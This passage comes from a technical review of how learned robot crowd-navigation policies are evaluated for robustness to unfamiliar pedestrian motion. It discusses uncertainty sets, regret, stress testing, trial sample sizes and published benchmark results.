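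Both works construct those sets from records. The designer counts what happened next in each situation, then admits every transition distribution that fits the counts well enough at a chosen confidence level. This protects against having watched too few people, but much less against kinds of people nobody watched. How much it protects against the latter depends on the order of the arguments in the Kullback–Leibler divergence used to measure fit. Let $f$ be the recorded frequencies, and let $D(f\,\|\,p)=\sum_j f_j\log(f_j/p_j)$ measure how badly a distribution $p$ fits them. In the set of all $p$ with $D(f\,\|\,p)\le\gamma$, events that never occurred in the records can have a total probability of up to $1-e^{-\gamma}$, or 9.5% for $\gamma=0.1$. Nilim and El Ghaoui also offer the set with the arguments exchanged, $D(p\,\|\,q)\le\gamma$, where $q$ is a reference distribution. An event with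 probability zero under $q$ then has probability zero under every $p$ in the set, however large $\gamma$ is. They therefore require $q$ to be positive everywhere, so the designer must decide how likely an unrecorded movement should be.

### Adaptation

A policy adapts if it does better after some experience of the change than it did on first meeting it. If $S_k(\pi,c)$ is its success rate at an encounter after $k$ earlier encounters in the same context, the gain is

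$$A_k(\pi,c)=S_k(\pi,c)-S_0(\pi,c).$$

An example in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026), restated here for a corridor, shows how adaptation and robustness interact. Everybody keeps left in some buildings and right in others. A robot that doesn't know which custom holds meets ten people, one after another, and gets past each one only if it picks the matching side. In the worst case, a robot without memory can do no better than toss a coin each time, which gets it past five people on average. A robot with memory tosses a coin for the first person, then repeats the choice if it worked and switches if it didn't. It gets past 9.5 people on average, and its $A_1$ is 0.5.

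Two slightly different sets can be built from the same two customs. If the custom may switch between encounters, the first encounter gives no information about the second, and the best guarantee is again five out of ten. If the outcomes of going left and going right can vary separately, the set includes people who block both sides, and the guarantee drops to zero.

Iyengar's method needs a set of this last type, which he calls rectangular. In a rectangular set, the adversary's choice for one state and action doesn't limit its choices for any other. The designer can then work out the best action backwards from the end of the episode, and Iyengar proves that a policy which looks only at the current state and the time does as well as one that remembers everything. A designer who uses his method therefore assumes that the robot gains nothing by adapting to what it has seen earlier in the episode.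 Iyengar acknowledges that rectangularity isn't always appropriate. However, *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows that this backward calculation works in general only for rectangular sets, including a looser type that is independent across states but not across actions. For other sets, Grand-Clément shows that even finding the worst case of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an algorithm that stays fast as the problem grows. Designers can therefore end up choosing a set more for ease of calculation than for how people behave.

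Whether adaptation counts as zero-shot generalisation depends on where the experimenter ends the episode. Kirk and colleagues count improvement within an episode by a policy with memory, but not improvement from one episode to the next. A robot that adapts as it passes ten people in a corridor has therefore generalised zero-shot if the whole delivery round is one episode, but not if each encounter is a separate episode.

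### Robust to which motion?

Claims that a policy is "robust to unmodelled human motion" usually leave out $U$. The argument that these claims are incomplete has five premises.

1. A policy is robust over a set of motions only if its success rate stays within a stated margin for every motion in the set.
2. A claim that names no set covers every motion that people can cause.
3. People can run straight at a robot, faster than it can drive.
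4. In open space, a person who does this will catch the robot, whatever its policy.
5. Contact with a person is a failure.

Therefore, no policy is robust to all human motion. A claim of robustness can be true only for a smaller set of motions, and nobody can assess the claim without knowing which motions that set includes.

Premise 4 follows from simple arithmetic. Let $d$ be the gap between the two bodies, $u$ the person's speed and $v$ the robot's top speed, with $u>v$. If the person always heads for the robot's current position, the robot can delay contact longest by driving directly away, but the gap still closes at $u-v$, so she reaches it within $d/(u-v)$ seconds. CrowdNav's robot has a top speed of 1 m/s. Starting 5 m away, a runner at 3 m/s needs at most 2.5 s to reach it, and somebody walking at 1.34 m/s, the average desired speed in Helbing and Molnár's model, needs at most 14.7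 s. The robot can escape if it reaches its goal or a closing door first, so the premise specifies open space and assumes that the goal is far enough away.

Premise 5 could be challenged by counting contact as a failure only if the robot was moving at the time. Under that definition, a robot that never moves is robust to every human motion, but it delivers nothing. If the robot must also reach its destination, a person can make it fail without any contact by standing in its way for long enough.

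The usual reply disputes premise 2 on the grounds that people aren't pursuers and that "human motion" means plausible human motion. That is a fair reading, but it concedes the conclusion, because the claim now covers a smaller set of motions and depends on what that set includes. Speed can't determine which motions are plausible, since an ordinary walker is already faster than the robot. The pursuer is implausible because of her intention, and intentions vary from place to place. Hardly anyone chases a robot in an office, but children in the shopping mall did much the same for fun.

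So somebody has to specify the set. Often the simulator's developer does this, and may not think of it as a decision. For example, capping walking speed excludes joggers. In Nilim and El Ghaoui's method, the designer specifies the set by choosing the confidence level. In benchmarks, the people who build the test specify it. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms rather than navigation, defines 42 types of change. Its builders reviewed all 1,648 altered tasks six times, correcting or removing any that had become invalid or physically impossible. This review is sensible, since an impossible task can't be used to evaluate a policy, but it also means that a few researchers' sense of what is reasonable limits the robustness that the benchmark can measure.

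The people who manage a hospital or a station know best who runs there and what people push through the corridors, and they bear much of the harm if the set of motions is too small. But they rarely have that knowledge as a list of speeds and paths. Developers can write such a list, but they have a reason to limit it to what their robot already handles. Publishing the set before the test would at least stop them from changing it afterwards.

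A probabilistic claim, such as "robust to 99% of what people do here", is about a distribution $q$ that someone has to estimate from records of the site, and it sets no limit on the worst 1%.

### Success, loss and regret

Once the set is fixed, there are three common ways to score a policy on it. Absolute success is $S(\pi,c)$, the success rate in the new condition. Loss is $S_{\text{train}}(\pi)-S(\pi,c)$, the drop from the training condition. Regret is $S^{*}(c)-S(\pi,c)$, where $S^{*}(c)$ is the success rate of the best possible policy for the new condition. These scores can rank the same two policies differently.

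| | Training crowd | Hurried commuters | Strolling visitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 95% | 55% | 70% |
| Policy B | 80% | 50% | 90% |
| Best possible policy | 97% | 60% | 98% |

Among the commuters, policy A succeeds more often than B, but its success rate has fallen 40 points from training, while B's has fallen only 30. B is therefore more robust when judged by loss, but A does better by regret, with 5 points to B's 10. In any single condition, regret ranks the policies in the same order as absolute success, because it subtracts each policy's success rate from the same number.

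Regret and success rate can rank policies differently when each policy is judged by its worst result across several conditions. A has the better worst-case success rate, at 55% to B's 50%, but B has the better worst-case regret, at 10 points to A's 28. A's main weakness is among the strolling visitors, where it has its highest regret and nearly every run could have succeeded. Worst-case success misses this because the commuters are hard for every policy and set the minimum for both A and B. *Regret Based Robust Solutions for Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2015) considers regret for this kind of problem and notes that most earlier work had maximised the worst-case value.

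A station manager choosing a robot to work among commuters should look at its absolute success rate among commuters. The drop in success between training and new conditions helps show how far a published figure can be trusted somewhere new, and Kirk and colleagues see a case for preferring the policy with the smaller drop on those grounds. But they mainly advise reporting test performance and using the drop as a supplement. A policy that often fails to begin with has less success to lose, so a smaller drop doesn't necessarily mean better performance. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, when something changed during a task, the success rate of an arm policy called OpenVLA fell by 28.2 percentage points, and that of its successor, OpenVLA-OFT, fell by 32.5. OpenVLA was more robust by that measure, but it succeeded 36.4% of the time in those tests, compared with 64.6% for OpenVLA-OFT.

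Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *IndustryNAU*, built 24 simulated warehouses with moving workers and forklifts. They trained policies with DAgger and with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, once in all 24 warehouses and once with six left out. They then tested each policy on 24 new routes in those six. Leaving the six out of training cut DAgger from 11 successful routes to 6, and PPO from 16 to 10. DAgger lost one fewer route than PPO but a larger share of its successes, 45% against 38%. A difference of one route in 24 is too small to rank the two methods by how well they generalise, and Li and colleagues call these results descriptive. The experiment also varied the layout of the building rather than the way people moved.

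Regret is the hardest of the three to measure, because nobody knows the best possible policy. Li and colleagues' results include two possible substitutes for it. The first is a conventional planner with a full map, which reached every goal. Measured against it, the two policies trained without the six warehouses have regrets of 75 points (DAgger) and 58 points (PPO). These figures are probably too high, because the policies had no map and perhaps no policy with their sensors could match the planner. The second is the PPO policy trained in all the warehouses, which gives regrets of 42 and 25 points. These may be too low, because a better policy could exist. The planner's success rate would probably also be lower under CrowdNav's rule that a collision ends the episode, since contact doesn't end a run in this benchmark and obstacles held up about 5.5% of its forward moves.

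### New motion made of familiar parts

Suppose the training data contains single people walking at 1 to 2 m/s and couples who always walk at 1 m/s. In the test, a couple jogs past at 2 m/s. Kirk and colleagues call this combinatorial interpolation, because each factor has a value that occurred in training but the combination did not. A couple moving at 3 m/s would be extrapolation, because nobody in the training data moved that fast.

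Kirk and colleagues also give a geometric definition, which classifies the jogging couple differently. A new context counts as combinatorial interpolation if it lies within the convex hull of the training contexts, the smallest region without dents that contains them all, and as extrapolation if it lies outside. On a plot of group size against speed, the training contexts span a triangle with corners at (1, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 1), and the jogging couple, at (2, 2), is outside it. Kirk and colleagues' own example has the same problem. Training varies friction between 0.5 and 1 with gravity at 1, or gravity between 0.5 and 1 with friction at 1. They class a test with both at 0.5 as combinatorial interpolation, but that point is outside the hull, because its values add up to 1 and those of every point in the hull add up to at least 1.5.

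Whether human motion counts as new also depends on how it is divided into parts. Almost every walk is new as a whole path, but when cut into quarter-second steps, it almost always consists of velocities that appeared thousands of times in a CrowdNav policy's training. A better question is whether the right response to the whole follows from the right responses to the parts. Responding correctly to each person separately is often enough for two strangers, but not for a couple walking arm in arm.

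Kirk and colleagues expect new combinations of familiar values to be easier than values beyond the training range. They rank new values of a factor whose values have no natural order as hardest. One such factor is what a person near the robot is doing, such as walking, filming it or blocking it for fun. Kirk and colleagues see no reason why standard reinforcement learning should respond correctly to new values of this kind, and think success would require prior knowledge or adaptation.

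New combinations can still be very hard. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* tested five arm policies with a change in the task's conditions and, separately, with a change in the surroundings, and their success rates were between 70 and 99%. If the two changes caused failures independently, success rates with both at once should have been between 63 and 87%, but they were between 9 and 13%. The policies may not be the only cause. The benchmark has eight test tasks, and five very different policies all succeeded about one time in eight, so the combination may have made most of the tasks impossible.

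To test recombination, experimenters have to know which combinations were missing from training. Kirk and colleagues point out that this is difficult when a random seed generates the whole scene, and they recommend environments in which the experimenter sets the important factors directly. In CrowdNav, for example, two walkers may happen to walk side by side for a few seconds. Before claiming that couples are new to the policy, an experimenter needs to define how long two people must stay together to count as a couple, then count how often the simulator produces such pairs.

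### When the training data are undisclosed

For a policy trained in CrowdNav, anyone can read the simulator's code and see what it leaves out. This isn't possible for large pretrained models whose developers don't release the training data. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Li and colleagues also let eleven vision-language models, which take in images and text, drive the warehouse robot. The best, Gemini 3.8 Flash, reached 59% of its goals, against 74% for a PPO policy. Li and colleagues call the models "zero-shot", meaning that they had no training for this task. Kirk and colleagues use "zero-shot generalisation" for a comparison between known training contexts and known test contexts. Without knowing the training distribution $p$, nobody can calculate $G_{\text{new}}$ or tell whether the test lay outside $p$.

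Experimenters can partly check whether a test goes beyond a model's training data by building new scenes, as Li and colleagues did, and testing models whose training ended before the scenes were public. Such a model is unlikely to have trained on those exact warehouses, but it may well have trained on footage of people walking between shelves. That footage contains no commands to a robot, so the training data could include the motion but not the right response to it. Researchers who claim novelty should therefore specify whether they mean the motion or the response.

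Experimenters can also look for signs of memorising. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* describes arm policies that still made grasping motions after somebody had removed the object, and that moved almost identically when meaningless text replaced their instructions. This shows that the policies didn't respond to important changes, but, as the paper's authors accept, it doesn't prove that memorising was the cause. A sensible response wouldn't prove that a situation was new either, since the model could have learned that response from examples of the same situation.

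Most of the useful measurements can be made without knowing the training data. Absolute success and worst-case success over a stated set depend only on the test, and so does regret once there is a reference policy. Only claims about what lay outside training require knowing what the training contained, and those claims can be limited to the part that is known. In one *LIBERO-Pro2.0* experiment, the researchers further trained $\pi_{0.5}$, a large pretrained policy, on ten demonstrations for each of eight tasks. Its average success on other tasks under five kinds of change rose from 47.9% to 70.1%. The researchers describe these test tasks as "held out from additional fine-tuning" and make no claim about what the original training contained.

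## How robustness to unfamiliar human motion is tested

Most crowd-navigation studies assume that pedestrians follow one avoidance rule and then test the robot under that same rule, as *Crowd-Aware Robot Navigation for Pedestrians with Multiple Collision Avoidance Strategies* (2021) points out. Such a test can only show whether the robot generalises to new scenes. To find out how a policy handles motion absent from its training, experimenters have to change how people move in the test, and every way of doing so makes the test less realistic or the cause of a failure less certain.

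### Changing the simulated crowd

The easiest test is to change the pedestrian model, for instance by training a robot among ORCA walkers and testing it among social-force walkers. If the map, starting positions and number of people stay the same, any change in success comes from the new model and the situations it leads to. The result applies only to that pair of models, though, and both leave out many of the same human behaviors. Some simulators offer more variety. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2023) describes HuNavSim, whose social-force walkers can also be curious, fearful or aggressive.

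Crowds that mix ORCA and social-force walkers can compromise the test. ORCA assumes that both walkers in an encounter will help avoid a collision, so its walkers may collide with social-force walkers before the robot is near them. The 2021 paper rejected mixed crowds for this reason. Sigal, Lin and Moon (2023) used them in *Improving Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Training Regimes for Social Robot Navigation*, in spaces with about twice the area or twice the crowd density of the training scenes. Because the rules changed together with the area or the density, the overall success rate doesn't show how much the mixture contributed.

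A narrower test changes only whether people respond to the robot. In *Learning When to Adapt* (Santjoko, Cinun and colleagues, 2026), every pedestrian follows ORCA, but only the reactive ones avoid the robot. The direction of the change matters. *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (2026) trains a robot among simulated people who can't see it, then tests it among people who can. This shift is probably easy, since people now do part of the avoiding. The test provides little evidence about how a robot trained among courteous people would handle people who ignore it.

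Experimenters can also increase a shift gradually. *Stranger Danger! Identifying and Avoiding Unpredictable Pedestrians in RL-based Social Robot Navigation* (2024) adds random noise to ORCA walkers and plots success over 500 trials as the noise grows. The curve shows where a policy begins to fail, which a test at a single noise level can't. The paper acknowledges that real people don't move with Gaussian noise. Someone who stops to read a message makes one large, deliberate change, whereas noise produces many small changes that mostly cancel out.

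Results from tests of pedestrian speed and density can be hard to interpret. In *SNAP* (2026), raising the number of pedestrians from 10 to 16 lowered the success rate from 82.0% to 73.2%, and faster walking lowered it much more. The robot is about 1.5 m long and sees only a 5 by 5 m map centred on itself, so a person approaching head-on enters the map about 1.75 m from the robot's front. If the robot stands still, it has about 2.2 s before contact with a person walking at 0.8 m/s, and 1.2 s at 1.5 m/s. *SNAP* attributes the drop in success at higher speeds to this limited view. A policy trained among fast walkers would have the same limit, so experimenters would need to test one to tell how much of the drop came from unfamiliar speed.

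Success rates also don't show how a robot failed. *TASC* (2026) compares a policy trained with exactly seven pedestrians with another trained on crowds of varying size. Among five pedestrians, the first succeeded in 89.3% of episodes and the second in 93.4%. The second did better because it hit walls less often (1.9%, against 6.0% for the first), although it hit people slightly more often (4.5% against 3.5%). The researchers trained the seven-pedestrian policy only once, so they call the comparison indicative.

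Two tests in *DenseCAvoid* (2020) change where people come from. In one, the robot drives against a stream of 15 people in a narrow corridor, so the test combines flow direction, density and tight walls. In the other, three or four people suddenly appear 1 to 2 m in front of the robot. This isolates its reaction to a blocked path, but real people don't suddenly appear, and the closest equivalent is probably someone stepping out from behind a corner.

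Testing a robot's response to groups requires a simulator that can keep people together, such as PedsimROS, which adds group behaviour to the social force model. To isolate the effect of grouping, a test would run the same number of people at the same speed, once walking separately and once in pairs.

### Replayed people and other people's simulators

Some tests replay recordings of real pedestrians, which contain stops, groups and hesitations that no one had to program. Replay isolates the effect of real paths, speeds and timing because it uses no pedestrian model. SocNavBench, another benchmark that Francis and colleagues describe, replays pedestrians from two well-known sets of outdoor recordings. In *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) extract pedestrian paths from walking-tour videos and test on 2,155 episodes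 from cities not in their training videos.

But replayed people can't respond to the robot, so Francis and colleagues note that their motion stops being realistic once the robot departs from what happened in the recording. This can even make the test easier. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the robot starts where the person filming a walking tour was, so some pedestrians may move out of its way because they were avoiding that person. The software that smooths the pedestrians' paths also assumes constant velocity, which could soften the abrupt stops that make real people difficult to navigate around.

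In reply, Wang and colleagues also trained policies among social-force walkers and among walkers moved by Trajectron++, a learned trajectory predictor, then tested the policies in all three kinds of crowd. The policy trained on replay did better overall than the other two, including in the independent simulator Arena. This is a good argument for training on replay, but replay still can't be used to score encounters in which the robot and the pedestrians have to respond to each other.

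An independent simulator such as Arena prevents researchers from adjusting the maps and people to suit their own policy. Arena also supplies learned and conventional planners for comparison. But moving a policy to Arena changes the map, the robot's dynamics, the sensing and the pedestrians all at once, so a failure there has many possible causes. The pedestrians' motion may also be familiar, because the version of Arena that Francis and colleagues describe uses the social force model, which many policies were already trained with.

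### Searching for failures

A random test seldom includes the particular sequence of moves that would make a robot fail. Adaptive stress testing looks for such sequences with reinforcement learning. This time the robot's policy stays fixed, and the learner controls the disturbances, which in a crowd would be people's moves. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the problem as an optimisation. If $b_t$ stands for what the people do at step $t$, and $E$ is the set of failures, such as collisions, the search solves

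$$\max_{b_0,\dots,b_T}\; P(s_0,b_0,\dots,s_T,b_T)\quad\text{subject to}\quad s_T\in E.$$

The search finds the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure. It includes a likelihood term because an unrestricted adversary could chase the robot down. The term ranks failures caused by a person hesitating at a bad moment above those caused by a person charging at the robot.

Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, point out that the probability of the most likely failure is an upper bound on the probability of every other failure. This bound applies to each sequence separately, so the total probability of failure can be much higher. If the most likely failure has a probability of one in a billion and ten million others are equally likely, the robot fails in 1% of episodes. The bound also requires the search to have found the true maximum, which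 reinforcement learning can't guarantee. The probability $P$ of each sequence also comes from the simulator. A search among slightly noisy ORCA walkers will never find a shove, because the simulator gives shoves zero probability.

Engineers can also learn little from a single failure. *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2023) uses quality-diversity search, which collects many failures that differ in chosen respects. Its experiments concern shared control and shared workspaces, but it sketches a version for navigation that would maximise the robot's time to its goal while varying features such as pedestrians' average speed, the curvature of their paths and how long the robot stands idle. *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025) applies a related method to four-legged robots, evolving test scenes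 towards failure instead of generating them at random. These searches show that failures exist and what they look like, but how often a search finds them does not indicate how often they would happen in a hospital.

### Trials with real people

Francis and colleagues distinguish several kinds of study with real people. In a field study, the robot meets passers-by who are not part of the experiment. A deployment takes place somewhere partly under the experimenters' control, such as their own office building. In a laboratory experiment, the experimenters give participants instructions. Staged events fall in between, such as a "Robot Happy Hour" where recruits socialise while robots drive around them.

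Researchers can make an unusual behaviour repeatable by instructing people to perform it. *From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds* (2023) tests a robot on a journey of about 5.8 m across a laboratory under three scripted conditions. In the "cooperative" condition, three people walk between the corners of the room along with the robot, and in the "aggressive" condition, a single person swaps corners with it. The drawback is that people who act out aggression do what the experimenter imagined, and they know that the robot is part of an experiment.

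*Structured Graph Network for Constrained Robot Crowd Navigation with Low Fidelity Simulation* (2024) tested a robot among people in a university building. The robot reached its goals without collisions whether people reacted to it or ignored it, but it failed when they deliberately blocked its way. The paper attributes this to the lack of such behaviour in its simulator. The evidence comes from watching the runs, and the robot was already unreliable, with a reported success rate of 75% over 3 to 4 m.

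Passers-by behave more naturally, but no one can repeat an encounter with them. People in a deployment also change as they gain experience with the robots. Francis and colleagues report that users new to robots were less tolerant of errors than robot researchers, and that the staff who looked after the robots were the most tolerant. A test in the first week may therefore capture different behaviour from a test in the tenth.

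Francis and colleagues recommend a safety layer that overrides dangerous commands, or a person ready to stop the robot. Either is most likely to intervene when people do something unfamiliar. Unless experimenters count each intervention as a failure, they measure the combined performance of the policy and the safeguard.

### Changes before and during an episode

Most of these tests set the new condition before the episode starts. *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, the benchmark for robot arms, calls this a static shift and distinguishes it from a runtime intervention, which begins during the episode and depends on what has happened so far. In matched tests of the two, researchers moved the target location for an object, and a policy called LingBot-VA succeeded 56.7% of the time if the move came beforehand and 29.2% if it came partway through. When they changed the camera instead, it succeeded 6.3% of the time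 if the change came beforehand and 60.8% if it came partway through. A policy's score on one kind of test is therefore a poor predictor of its score on the other. LingBot-VA ranked first of the 17 policies under runtime interventions but third under static shifts.

Santjoko and colleagues ran a similar pair of tests for navigation. In the "mixed" crowd, half of the people react to the robot, and each person stays the same type throughout. The "time-varying" crowd starts out the same, but each person has a 5% chance of switching type at every step, which at CrowdNav's usual time step means about once every five seconds. The robot uses people's recent movements to estimate who is reacting to it. These estimates were right 84.6% of the time in the mixed crowd and 77.1% in the time-varying one. The robot's success rate fell only from 96.1% to 94.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

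Changing a person's behaviour partway through an episode is a different test from keeping her type fixed, because the robot has already acted on the old behaviour. The robot gathers more evidence about a fixed type every second, but after a switch, a policy with memory is left with several seconds of misleading evidence. The robot may also have already entered a gap that depended on her giving way.

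The timing of the change can bias the comparison. If everyone's motion changes after ten seconds, a fast robot may already have passed them. If people change when the robot comes within 2 m, a robot that keeps its distance never triggers the change. Experimenters should report how many episodes included it. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* adds a control in which some runs keep showing the policy the last image from before the change. If the policy does no better with live images, it isn't making good use of the new information.

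### Telling a harder scene from failed transfer

A drop in success can have several causes, and a sound test needs controls to separate them. The simplest control is to run each scene twice from the same random seed, once with the shift and once without. Suppose a robot fails in 50 of 500 ordinary scenes and in 90 of the same 500 with the shift, including 30 that it fails both times. The shift has turned 60 successes into failures and 20 failures into successes, a net loss of 8 percentage points. The 95% interval on that loss is plus or minus about 3.4 points, compared with 4.3 if the two sets of scenes had been unrelated. Pairing also identifies the 60 scenes that changed from success to failure, which are the ones worth watching. However, a shared seed fixes only the stream of random numbers. If the new pedestrian model draws more of them per step, later goals will differ too, unless the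 simulator uses a separate stream for goals.

Test results also depend on chance in training. Two policies trained by the same method with different seeds can behave differently in unfamiliar scenes, and running more test episodes on one of them won't reveal this. To compare methods, researchers need to train each one several times with different seeds and report the spread of results.

The third control is a planner that does not use learning. *SOCIALGYM* (Holtz and Biswas, 2021) shows why this control is necessary. Its simulated robot repeatedly chooses to stop, head for its goal, follow a person or pass one. Holtz and Biswas tested seven ways of making this choice on 2,000 random trials on the training map, then 2,000 trials on a new map with different walls and goals.

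| Controller | Type | Training map | New map |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoAlone | Hand-built, always heads for the goal | 97.5% | 97.3% |
| Reference | Hand-built, social | 89.4% | 92.4% |
| PIPS | Symbolic program learned from demonstrations | 88.9% | 89.2% |
| Behavioural cloning | Network trained by imitation | 92.3% | 49.9% |
| GAIL | Network trained by imitation | 83.3% | 18.9% |
| PPO | Network trained by reward | 55.1% | 47.2% |
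| DQN | Network trained by reward | 54.1% | 8.8% |

The reference controller gained 3.0 points on the new map, which Holtz and Biswas explain was larger and more open, with people more spread out. The new map therefore seems not to have been harder, although the five learned controllers' results alone could suggest it was. The most telling comparison is with the network cloned from the reference controller, which lost 42.4 points. Learning itself wasn't the problem, since PIPS learned from the same controller and lost nothing. The simulated people followed the same social force model on both maps, so the experiment demonstrates failed transfer to a new layout, not to new human behaviour.

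A hand-built planner can also be a misleading baseline, because it may be built on its own assumptions about people. In Sigal and colleagues' tests, the success rate of a robot steered by ORCA fell from almost 100% in the original setting to 36% in larger, denser mixed crowds. The learned policy of Chen and colleagues, with its original training, still succeeded in 83% of trials there. Anyone who judged the new scenes by ORCA alone would have overestimated their difficulty. Francis and colleagues recommend including at least a very simple baseline, such as a robot that drives straight toward its goal and stops for obstacles, which doesn't rely on others to help avoid collisions. Where possible, they suggest adding a strong baseline as well, such as a human driver.

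### How many trials are enough

Wang and colleagues' robot succeeded in 19 of 20 real-world trials. The 95% interval runs from the success rate at which 19 or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time to the rate at which 19 or fewer would. The two ends solve

$$20p^{19}(1-p)+p^{20}=0.025 \quad\text{and}\quad 1-p^{20}=0.025,$$

which gives 75.1% and 99.9%. A rival robot would have to manage only 13 out of 20 before a standard significance test (Fisher's exact test at the 5% level) could tell the two apart. Francis and colleagues suggest at least 30 trials with a real robot as a rule of thumb. Even 30 successes out of 30 leave a lower limit of 88%.

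Simulation makes large samples cheap. For 1,250 episodes with a success rate of 87%, the 95% interval is

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.87\times 0.13}{1250}}\approx \pm 0.019,$$

or about 2 percentage points either way. This covers only the luck of which scenes the simulator generated. It doesn't cover the difference between simulated and real people, which may be much larger.

The formula also assumes that episodes are independent. Wang and colleagues report 92.6% success on their replayed test episodes, with an interval from 91.4 to 93.7%. But those 2,155 episodes come from 19 videos, about 113 per video, and episodes from one video share a city, a camera carrier and often a street. The success rate on a new video is probably much less certain than this interval implies.

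Measuring rare collisions takes the largest samples. If the collision rate is $p$ per encounter, the chance of $n$ encounters without a collision is $(1-p)^n$. To rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 0.05 when $p=0.001$, so $n$ must be about 3,000. If one collision occurs, the requirement rises to about 4,700. At the rate of encounters in Hirose and colleagues' recordings, 3,000 encounters would take about 56 hours of driving.

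Those 3,000 encounters would still provide little evidence about how the robot handles people who behave unusually. If 1% of people deliberately block the robot, the sample contains about 30 encounters with blockers. Even if none of these ended in a collision, the collision rate among blockers could still be as high as 9.5%. To test an unfamiliar behaviour properly, researchers need to produce it on purpose, by instructing participants or using simulation.

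### Whose unfamiliar motion?

In nearly all of these tests, the researchers who built the policy also chose the shift, and they may unintentionally pick one that their method handles well. Independent benchmarks are the usual remedy, and they help. The 2021 iGibson Challenge, for example, compared entries from more than a dozen teams in the same simulated houses. But its pedestrians followed ORCA, so a policy trained in CrowdNav would already have seen pedestrians that follow that rule. Francis and colleagues tabulate nine benchmarks and protocols and list five of them as not testing corner cases at all.

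A more basic objection is that success among simulated people proves little about how a policy will handle real ones. Simulation can still be useful. Francis and colleagues recommend it for filtering out bad policies before testing them around real people, and it lets researchers test many policies in identical scenes, which they can't do with real crowds. A policy that fails when simulated walkers speed up slightly has a problem worth knowing about. But failures need checking too, because the simulated motion that caused them may be something no person would do.

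Francis and colleagues propose a cycle that partly addresses both objections. Researchers first record field studies and deployments, then search the recordings for frequent or dangerous problems. They turn these problems into defined scenarios for laboratories and benchmarks, and the results guide the next round of data collection. The motion shifts being tested are then based on what people did near a robot instead of on a designer's guess, although behaviour too rare to appear in the recordings would still be missing.

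They also advise against defining scenarios too narrowly. In their "frontal approach", a person and a robot meet head-on in a space wide enough for both, and the definition allows the person to change direction or stop to answer a phone. Laboratory versions often require both to complete the crossing. If experimenters discard the runs in which someone stopped, they remove the unfamiliar motion from the test.

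## How crowd-navigation policies perform when pedestrians change

An early measurement of how unfamiliar pedestrian motion affects learned policies dates from 2020. In *Intent-Aware Pedestrian Prediction for Adaptive Crowd Navigation*, Katyal, Wang and colleagues (2021) report 500 simulated trials of each of two policies, first with pedestrians who moved as in training and then with pedestrians who moved differently. Successes for SARL, the policy of Chen and colleagues, fell from 490 to 425, and its collisions rose from 5 to 70. Successes for CADRL, an older policy that considers each person separately, fell from 455 to 420. SARL's lead shrank from 7 percentage points to 1, so the results in familiar crowds poorly predicted how the two policies would compare in unfamiliar ones.

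The article doesn't describe how the new motion differed from the old, which makes the result hard to use. In larger crowds with changed motion, SARL succeeded as few as 172 times out of 500. But there is no matching test in crowds of that size with familiar motion, so it is unclear how much of the drop the changed motion caused.

### Rushing people, social-force people and groups

Yao and colleagues tested each change in pedestrian behavior separately. They trained each learned method with three random seeds in the 20-person version of CrowdNav, among pedestrians who followed ORCA and ignored the robot. They then tested each resulting policy on 1,250 episodes per condition. In the first new condition, 20% of the pedestrians could move at up to 2 m/s, twice the robot's top speed. In the second, all pedestrians followed the social force model instead of ORCA. In the third, pedestrians moved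 in tight groups.

The table gives success rates, with standard deviations across the three trainings after the ± sign. The two methods without learning have no standard deviations. MPC (model-predictive control) is a conventional planner that repeatedly optimises the next stretch of the robot's path. SafeCrowdNav and CrowdNav++ are earlier learned policies. The last method is also learned. It receives estimates of how wrong its predictions of people's movements have been, and it is trained with a limit on entering areas where people might be.

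| Method | Training conditions | 20% rushing | Social-force people | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORCA | 67.8% | 60.3% | 92.6% | 49.4% |
| MPC | 73.8% | 49.8% | 89.8% | 69.1% |
| SafeCrowdNav | 89.1 ± 3.2% | 69.7 ± 4.6% | 91.3 ± 0.6% | 75.7 ± 2.0% |
| CrowdNav++ | 86.1 ± 0.6% | 73.2 ± 1.2% | 92.5 ± 1.4% | 81.8 ± 15.2% |
| Method of Yao and colleagues | 96.9 ± 0.7% | 87.2 ± 4.1% | 99.0 ± 0.5% | 94.1 ± 3.5% |

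Every method's success rate fell when four of the 20 people rushed. CrowdNav++ lost 13 percentage points and SafeCrowdNav lost 19. MPC lost the most, 24 points, and since MPC learned nothing from the training crowd, overfitting to ORCA walkers can't explain its loss. A planner still makes assumptions about people in its predictions and cost-function weights, and someone moving at twice the robot's speed is hard to avoid whatever a method assumes.

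Regret, the gap between a policy's success rate and the best possible rate in the same crowd, helps to separate a harder crowd from a policy that transfers badly. The best method reached 87.2% among rushing people, so the best possible rate there is at least that high. CrowdNav++'s success rate fell 13 points among rushing people, but the best method's fell too, so the gap between them grew only from 10.8 points to 14.0. SafeCrowdNav's gap grew from 7.8 points to 17.5, which took it from slightly ahead of CrowdNav++ to slightly behind. The gaps among rushing people are lower bounds on regret, because the best method hadn't trained with rushing people either, and a policy that had might do better.

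The most robust method looks less robust when measured by collisions. Its collision rate more than quadrupled among rushing people, from 2.9% to 12.8%, while that of CrowdNav++ roughly doubled, from 13.8% to 26.7%. It still collided much less often than CrowdNav++ in both crowds, but a hospital that had accepted it based on the 2.9% figure would have underestimated the risk by a larger factor than one that had relied on CrowdNav++'s 13.8%.

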